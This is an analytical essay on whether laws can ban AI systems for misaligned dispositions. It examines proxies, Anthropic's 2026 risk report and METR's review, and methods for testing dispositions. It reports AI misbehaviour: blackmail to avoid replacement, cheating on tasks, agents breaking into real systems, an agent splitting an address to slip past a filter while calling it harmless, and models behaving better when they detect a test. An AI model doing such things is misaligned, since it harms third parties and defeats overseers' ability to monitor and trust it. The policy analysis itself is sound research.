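# Banning AI systems for misaligned dispositions that cannot be confirmed before deployment

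## What it would mean to ban an AI system for its dispositions

Most laws about AI govern conduct, such as what a company must document, what a user may not generate, or where a business may not use an automated decision. A smaller group of proposals would forbid certain systems outright because they might pursue goals nobody wanted. Researchers call such systems misaligned. A ban on building or releasing them is easy to write but hard to enforce. An inspector would have to decide whether a particular model is misaligned when it may have behaved well in every test so far and no accepted test can settle the question in advance.

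European regulators already use a weaker form of this idea. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The law firm BCLP notes that the code's appendix lists "misalignment with human intent" and lawlessness among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. But this is a duty to assess, which a company can meet with an honest but uncertain estimate, while a ban requires a yes-or-no decision.

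### Ability and inclination

A capability is what a system can do if it tries or is made to try. A disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, including ones it has not yet encountered. Evaluators usually call this a "propensity", which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours.

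A system is misaligned if it is disposed to pursue goals that its developers and users did not want. This definition assumes that the wishes of developers and users are the ones that count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows the standard to be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to whichever party's intended objectives it pursues. Under that definition, a chatbot that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse is aligned to the developer and not, in that instance, to the user. A program that criminals build to steal money, and that does steal money, is aligned to its developers. A ban on misalignment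 would not cover that program, so other laws have to address it.

An AI system can be able to do harm without being inclined to, and the reverse is also possible. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model completed every test in the hardest cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a simulated corporate network with strong defences, so it can plainly do harm. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it cheated in only 0.8% of runs on the reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That test measures how often agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Such cheating is only one kind of bad behaviour, so the low rate is limited evidence of the model's inclinations. In September,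 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in simulated exercises more often than previous OpenAI models had.

As an example of the reverse case, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended it to send such messages, so in that sense it was misaligned, but nothing suggests that it could have carried out the threats.

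The evidence so far suggests that an inspector cannot infer a model's inclinations from its abilities. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, evaluators gave models hacking exercises with a defined scope and used a second AI model to search the records for actions outside that scope. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI concluded that the details of training shape it substantially. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models harmful tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to misuse those tools. Models with low misuse rates in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2%, had much higher rates under pressure, and the rates reached 59.3%. A misuse rate therefore describes a model's disposition only under the conditions in which it was measured.

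There is a further difference, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put in mathematical form. In a standard model of ability testing, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steeply success rises, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves,

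σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. The result is a hill. Success is likely only while θ, now the strength of the tendency, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and both limits vary from task to task. Suppose a system may take $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average ($15), and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

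A legislature can ban AI systems above a set level of ability, but a single upper limit does not work for a tendency that is dangerous at both extremes. A tendency to follow instructions, for example, is dangerous when it is too weak and when it is so strong that the system will help with any crime. Methods for measuring tendencies are also new. The experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, but none of the four was misalignment. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added more tendencies from psychometric work on AI.

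### Why a good purpose is no defence

Lawyers have long experience with bans on things that can also be used harmlessly. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison, because a flat ban on toxic chemicals would have shut down much of the chemical industry. Article II, in the text that the OPCW (the treaty's enforcement body) publishes, makes toxic chemicals weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The same substance can therefore be a weapon or a raw material, depending on what people intend to do with it.

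Purpose is also hidden, but it leaves physical evidence. The clause on types and quantities lets inspectors check a factory's stated purpose against the chemicals it holds. If a factory claims to make pesticide but holds far more of a chemical than pesticide production could use, inspectors have reason to doubt the claim.

This reasoning does not carry over to a misaligned AI system. Its developer may sincerely want a helpful assistant, and may have the emails, budgets and training plans to prove it. Those records would look the same whether the training had worked or failed, because misalignment is a gap between what people intended and what the system tends to do. The danger lies in the system's behaviour, so the developer's good purpose does not show that the system is safe. The part of the chemical case that still applies is the practice of counting something visible.

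### Clarity, proof and timing

Anyone drafting a ban on misaligned systems faces three separate questions: whether they can state the ban clearly, whether anyone can show that it applies to a given system, and whether they can show this early enough to matter.

A ban on misaligned systems is hard to define clearly. Every model that AISI examined for cheating attempted it some of the time. If cheating counts as pursuing an unwanted goal, a literal ban would forbid all of them. The law would need to specify how much misalignment is too much, and cheating rates vary widely. Faisal reports that on the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The law would also need to separate serious faults from minor ones. In one of those tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a fault,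 but hardly what legislators mean by losing control of AI. Some drafters avoid the difficulty with an outcome definition, which identifies the banned system by the harm it could cause.

A ban applies only once someone has established a particular fact, called its trigger. When the evidence cannot settle that fact, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses if it cannot prove its case. If the government must prove that a model is misaligned, a ban triggered by misalignment would almost never apply. If the developer must prove that its model is not misaligned, the same ban might apply to every advanced model and so act as a general moratorium.

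A ban could apply before training, before internal use, or before release. Before training, there is no model to examine, only a plan for the computing power, method and data. Before internal use, the developer can test the model, but staff have not yet set it to work on the company's own code and machines. Before release, there may also be a record of internal use, but by then the model has been running for a while.

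Ordinary product regulation concentrates on release. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) explains that this seems natural because a faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road. He argues that advanced AI is different because nobody can yet reliably judge a finished system's safety by examining it, and because a system can do damage during development. When he wrote, the second claim rested largely on what future systems might do. AISI has since described a real case. Its staff had misconfigured a hacking exercise so that no one could solve it, and the model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

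The risk of theft and leaks adds to the case for acting early. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a laboratory may find a model too dangerous to release and still have it on its servers, where it could be stolen or leaked. But a rule that applies before training has to rest on something other than the model's behaviour, because there is none yet.

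### Proxies and their two errors

A rule that cannot test for a disposition directly has to use a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the hidden property. The most familiar proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a practical measure because regulators can quantify it, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. The paper recommends using it as a first filter to find models that need closer scrutiny.

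A rule that only selects AI systems for closer inspection can tolerate more false alarms than a ban can. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for rules such as registration, where a mistake burdens a developer with little more than paperwork, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis where a rule would stop deployment. It adds that a rough proxy may be the only workable one until governments have agencies able to evaluate the systems themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is stricter, arguing that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

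A rule based on a proxy is over-inclusive if it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, and most rules do some of both. In a made-up example, developers build 100 new systems, 10 of which are misaligned. A law bans every system above a certain level of capability. That covers 40 systems, including 9 of the misaligned ones, so the law bans 31 systems that are not misaligned and misses one that is.

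| Invented example | Misaligned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the capability trigger (banned) | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Below the trigger (allowed) | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The law bans nine of the ten dangerous systems. It also bans 31 harmless systems, about a third of all the harmless ones, so 9 of the 40 banned systems, or 22.5%, are misaligned.

Whether that is a good record depends on which figure one looks at. A supporter can correctly say that the law catches 90% of the dangerous systems, and a developer whose product is among the 40 can correctly reply that it is probably harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a higher threshold caught only 15 systems, 6 of them misaligned, the misaligned share of the banned systems would rise to 40%, but four dangerous systems would not be banned.

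The example also makes a generous assumption about how well capability predicts disposition. If the two were unconnected, a trigger that caught 40 systems out of 100 would on average catch four of the ten misaligned ones, and 10% of the banned systems would be misaligned, the same share as in the whole population. AISI's cheating results look closer to this case, to the extent that cheating in an exercise resembles the behaviour a ban is meant to prevent.

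### When a ban pays

A simple rule shows how good a proxy has to be. Let p be the chance that a system caught by the trigger is misaligned, H the harm that banning a misaligned system avoids, and B the benefit lost when the law bans a harmless one. For each system caught, the expected gain is p × H and the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. The ban pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Dividing both sides by p × B gives H/B > (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.225, the right side is 0.775/0.225, or about 3.4, so the harm from one misaligned system must be more than about 3.4 times the benefit from one harmless system. The table gives the same ratio, since nine harms avoided have to outweigh 31 benefits lost.

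If a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the required ratio of 3.4 is easy to meet. Even at p = 0.01 the required ratio is only 99, and a disaster that killed thousands of people would be far more than 99 times as bad as losing the profit and convenience of most software products. This is the best argument for a crude proxy. It also supports capability triggers, even though capability may be weak evidence about p, because capability strongly affects H. A misaligned system that can break into a hardened network can do more damage than one that can only write rude messages.

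H also depends on the setting in which a system is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. A customer-service chatbot lacks opportunities for harm that the same model would have if it controlled cloud computers. Restricting what a system can access might therefore remove much of H while keeping most of B. The rule compares a ban with doing nothing, so it can make a ban look better than it is. Uuk and colleagues accept that safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, though they note that researchers dispute whether this would hold for highly capable systems.

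The larger problem is that nobody knows p. We could calculate it in the example only because we stipulated which ten systems were misaligned. A real inspector can fill in the totals at the right of the table, but none of the cells needed to calculate p. Enforcing a ban wouldn't reveal them either, because a banned system never runs, so nobody finds out whether it was harmless. If informed people put p anywhere between 0.02 and 0.3, the required ratio runs from 49 down to 2.3, and they can disagree about a ban even if they agree about everything else.

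Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, in models released up to mid-2025. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They declined to give a number and said that exact probabilities could be difficult to justify.

The rule also lets benefits offset harms, even when the harms cannot be undone. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, and society will mostly have lost time, but no legislature can reverse a permanent loss of control over a powerful system. Uuk and colleagues therefore invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to put off preventive measures against irreversible harm. They acknowledge the principle's main limit, which is that a society that tried to guard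 against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that a banned system would have helped to find. When evidence is weak, Uuk and colleagues mainly recommend seeking better evidence through independent risk assessments and incident reporting, and a regulator could begin both without first deciding which systems to ban.

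## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: how far testing can establish dispositions

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of the general kind that Uuk and colleagues ask for, though of its own products. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, and concludes that the risk was low as of mid-July. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that part in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, though it found the evidence weak. Anthropic has full access to its models and their training records, so a regulator could hardly expect to know more about their dispositions than Anthropic does.

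### Anthropic's argument

The assessment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 also had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

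Anthropic applies the word "misaligned" to single computations inside a model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes its definition, under which a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave). The computation need not be observable, and understanding it might take tools that do not exist yet. The definition is sensible for science because it separates bad motives from honest mistakes, but it would be unworkable as a legal trigger because a court would have to decide what a reasonable person would think of a computation that might not be observable.

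Anthropic lists eight ways in which misaligned computations could lead to catastrophe. A model might, for example, quietly put less effort into safety research, hide a back door in code to help a later model, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions within a major government. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into

p × H × u,

where p is again the probability of misalignment, H the harm to expect from it, and u the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true whatever the models are like, and it helps only if someone can measure the terms.

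*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through Anthropic's ratings of the terms, which are given in words. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, p is high because staff have seen it happen, but Anthropic rates H and u as low. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, in which case it should show up in testing. Anthropic thinks pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and is only mildly confident that it could prevent the harm if such misalignment did exist. Unknown misalignment could also be context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic rates the expected harm from this kind as low too, but with less confidence.

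Anthropic gives four arguments that its models are not pervasively misaligned. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, never showed severe misalignment of this kind. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the results were easy to spot, though the company says it has become less confident in this argument since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also thinks a model is highly unlikely to misbehave widely in use if it did not do so in training. Finally, Anthropic gave the models many chances to misbehave in tests and found nothing of this severity.

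All of this assumes that the models are bad at hiding things. Anthropic's first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the evidence, the models did poorly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this first one did. It also lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes as one of the report's limitations.

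The safeguards argument has the same weakness. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to try something harmful many times, that monitors could see some of the attempts, and that catching one would be enough to prompt a response. If monitors had a 30% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would all escape notice with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. But attempts by one model may not be independent. A model that acted only where nobody was watching would have almost no chance of being caught, however many attempts it made.

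Anthropic's monitoring record is mixed. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, though Mowshowitz notes that it did so only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but monitoring can be slow to catch them, since the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months.

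These incidents also affected the rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in 2025. Anthropic raised it to "low" in August 2026. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The Next Web quotes a review of the 2026 report, written by Claude at Anthropic's request, that described the choice as "genuinely contested inside the company".

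### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

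METR's agreement is therefore stronger evidence about H than about p. A model too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever its inclinations, but that safety ends when the model becomes more capable. Whether a ban on misaligned systems covered Mythos 5 would depend on who had the burden of proof. Neither Anthropic nor METR has found the model severely misaligned, so the government could not prove that it is, and METR thinks Anthropic's evidence falls far short of proving that it is not.

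Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They saw material withheld from the public, including examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claude's review of the report also complained that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about the models' alignment.

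Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the difficulty goes beyond one company. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that outsiders could check. Evaluators still have several ways to look for bad dispositions, and some work well for particular purposes.

### Tempting the model

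The most direct method is to put a model in a situation where misbehaving would benefit it and see what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models from several developers tried blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in newer models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

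A scenario like this can show that a disposition exists, but not how often it would matter, because the researchers built the situation to bring it out. To get a meaningful rate, evaluators have to run many models through the same varied set of tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does this for cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are at the extremes, and between them are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Differences that large are hard to attribute to chance. So evaluators can measure and compare at least some dispositions, as long as the bad behaviour is fairly common and easy to recognise. A law could already limit cheating rates, but nobody has shown that a low rate makes a model less likely to seize control.

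Rates also depend on how realistic the test is. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 11% to 35%. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI published its findings ten days before Axios covered the risk report, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published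 its rating.

Even a clear act of harm does not fully establish what the model was disposed to do. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may never cause any. He compares this to negligence law, in which a court judges an action by what people could have known at the time. For example, in all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a real company it believes is imaginary has done something different from a model that knows the company is real.

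Anthropic did not use this as a complete excuse. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security, as well as its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests and behaviour. So testing had found the relevant dispositions in advance, but this did not prevent the incidents.

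### Reading the written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

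A model's reasoning can also leave things out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, examined cases in which a model had clearly used a hint to the right answer that the researchers had slipped into a test question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Finding a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

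Training can make this worse. In October 2026 Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts more than to stop taking them. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement, but would have been less likely to catch the next shortcut than before the penalty.

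A developer could cause this by accident or on purpose, and the two would look alike from outside. Any rule that relies on written reasoning would give the developer a strong motive to make that reasoning look clean, so the regulator would need to know how the developer had trained the model as well as what the model wrote. Mowshowitz writes in a heading of his account of Anthropic's report that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This lapse weakens Anthropic's claim that its models are bad at hiding, because the claim depends partly on their reasoning being honest.

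### Examining the internal workings

A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that changes as it processes text. Researchers try to find patterns in those numbers that correspond to deception, suspicion of being tested, or other states. If this worked reliably, a model could not avoid detection just by choosing its words.

Anthropic's risk report includes a case of this, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Evaluators asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public web page, under rules that forbade internet access. After a filter blocked its first request, the agent split the address into pieces that the filter would not recognise, and in its written reasoning it called the new request a harmless check of the connection. When Anthropic decoded the model's internal activity, it found that the agent had been deliberately looking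 for a way round the restriction. The internal evidence corrected the written evidence in a case where the action was already suspicious.

Using the method to search for unsuspected faults is harder. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, another evaluator, trained a simple detector on a model's internal activity. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the detector caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. At those rates, the detector would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. An investigator could work through the flagged responses, but a court could not ban a model because of them.

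Detectors of this kind also need examples of deception to learn from, and researchers usually get these by telling a model to lie. A model that lies without being told to may not produce the same pattern. Nobody can check this without first finding examples of such lies.

### Audits of models with a planted goal

Researchers can make up for the lack of known cases by training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether investigators who do not know the goal can find it. Such an audit tests the investigators and their tools more than it tests the model.

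Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, including things rewarded by mistake. Three of four teams worked out the hidden goal. Those three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth had neither. This suggests that a regulator's inspector who can only send questions to a finished model is at a serious disadvantage.

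*AuditBench* (2026), a larger and later benchmark, gave more mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Several tools that did well in separate tests gave the agent little help. Tools for examining the models' internals were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and studied its replies. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

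That last result limits what audits can prove about an ordinary model. If the detection rate changes with the planting method, the rate for a goal that nobody planted could be higher or lower than any of the measured rates. Anthropic makes a related argument in its report, which says that its deliberately misaligned models were not subtle. The models that Anthropic knows how to misalign are easy to detect, which is mildly encouraging about models that have become misaligned in some other way.

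### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a problem for each of these methods. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if models behave better when they think they are being tested.

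System cards contain stronger evidence. In Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit included remarks by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some settings, although it generally stayed no higher than in earlier models. In early 2026, Apollo Research found no significant evidence of misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often.

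Evaluation awareness can come from training as well as from clumsy tests. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) further trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Such descriptions are widespread online, so developers will keep training new models on them.

Anthropic and AISI now disagree about a case of this sort. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in the setting of the AISI incident, and both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they differ over whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. These explanations have opposite implications for safety.

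Anthropic's position in the risk report is that awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them most in the case that matters, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most to gain from behaving well in tests. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to

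(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

If a misaligned model can usually recognise the test and so passes 80% of the time, the same formula gives about 8%. The evaluator sees the same test result in both cases but learns almost nothing from it in the second.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that evaluation awareness were not a problem, and that a model had passed every test. How low could an inspector say its failure rate was? If the true failure rate is r and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

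(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

For small r, the left side is close to e^(−rn), so rn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) and the upper limit is

r ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand clean tests therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses, and popular models handle far more than a million. An evaluator would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in a million uses. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that highly capable systems may need an error rate no higher than one in a billion, which would take about three billion clean tests to establish.

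Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the failure. It would be a fine record for a model that sometimes deletes the wrong file, and a terrible one for a model that sometimes tries to copy itself to outside computers. The dispositions that would justify a ban are the rare and serious ones, which are exactly those that testing is worst at excluding. (The 21% rate in the AISI exercise took only 43 runs to establish.)

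Even the 3/n figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use, and look like real use to the model. Evaluators who run 25 scenarios 120 times each have 3,000 runs, but only 25 independent tests if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The upper limit is then about 11%.

Now suppose the tests are independent, but 5% of real use is of a kind nobody thought to test. The clean record gives no information about that 5%, and more tests of the same sort would not help. In the worst case, the model would fail every time in that 5%, which is 50,000 failures in a million uses. This is the statistical version of Anthropic's worry about context-dependent misalignment, and it explains why the company is less confident about that kind.

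Tests also establish less when a model recognizes them. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of the 3,000 tests provide information, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognizes every test, the tests set no limit. An evaluator can estimate how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the model may suspect one without writing it down, so the recognition rate is uncertain too.

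### Impossibility proofs and ordinary standards

Some theorists argue that better tests would not fully solve the problem. Their simplest argument is that an evaluator can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems could behave identically on all of them but differently on the next one. For example, a program that behaves well until a certain date and badly afterwards will pass every test before that date. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that finite observation cannot, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs.

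Reading the program instead of testing it does not solve the problem. If a checker could always correctly determine whether any given program would ever do harm, someone could write a program that first runs a second program and does harm only if the second one finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the second program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist. Großmann cites a version of this result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), which covers monitors designed to decide whether an action will cause harm.

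Actual language models accept inputs of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is far too large to test them all. With 100,000 possible word-pieces, there are 10^5000 possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. Yao argues that checking the safety of a sufficiently flexible system is "coNP-complete". Roughly, this means that one harmful input proves a system unsafe and is easy to check once found, but no known method for proving that no such input exists stays fast in every case as systems grow. Yao then concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

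That conclusion is less decisive for a regulator than it sounds. Yao's framework counts a system as safe only if it is proven not to cause catastrophic harm for any possible input. Großmann concedes that the complexity results describe worst cases and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Nobody has proved that a particular model, given a specific job and set of permissions, is impossible to assess. An agent that can read a company's invoices but cannot send payments is easier to certify against theft than a general assistant with a bank account, regardless of either system's dispositions.

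Regulators in other fields also act without universal proof. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines after trials on a few thousand people, then keep watching for rarer side effects. An AI regulator could similarly require evidence that serious failures in a named use occur less than once in 10,000 tasks, along with monitoring for failures that the tests missed. Providing that evidence would take about 30,000 independent tests without a serious failure. This standard is demanding but not unusual, and the theorems do not rule it out.

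The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug cannot recognise a clinical trial. A regulator would need evidence that a model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking, and at present even the best evaluators cannot reliably supply it. They can supply it more easily for frequent, visible faults such as cheating than for a rare inclination to escape control. Yao sees three options when verification fails: limit what systems can do, accept some risk that nobody can measure, or invent new methods of assurance. METR thought Mythos 5 and Model 2 were probably safe enough because they could not yet do very much harm. A legislature can write a rule about a model's capacity for harm without knowing what the model is inclined to do.

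## The British and American superintelligence bills: banning by capability

Two bills from September 2026 would ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most or all mental tasks. Both define it by a system's capabilities, so a prosecutor would not have to prove anything about how the system tends to behave.

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP proposed it rather than the government, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill, although they were exploring narrower measures on national security.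 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### What the British bill bans

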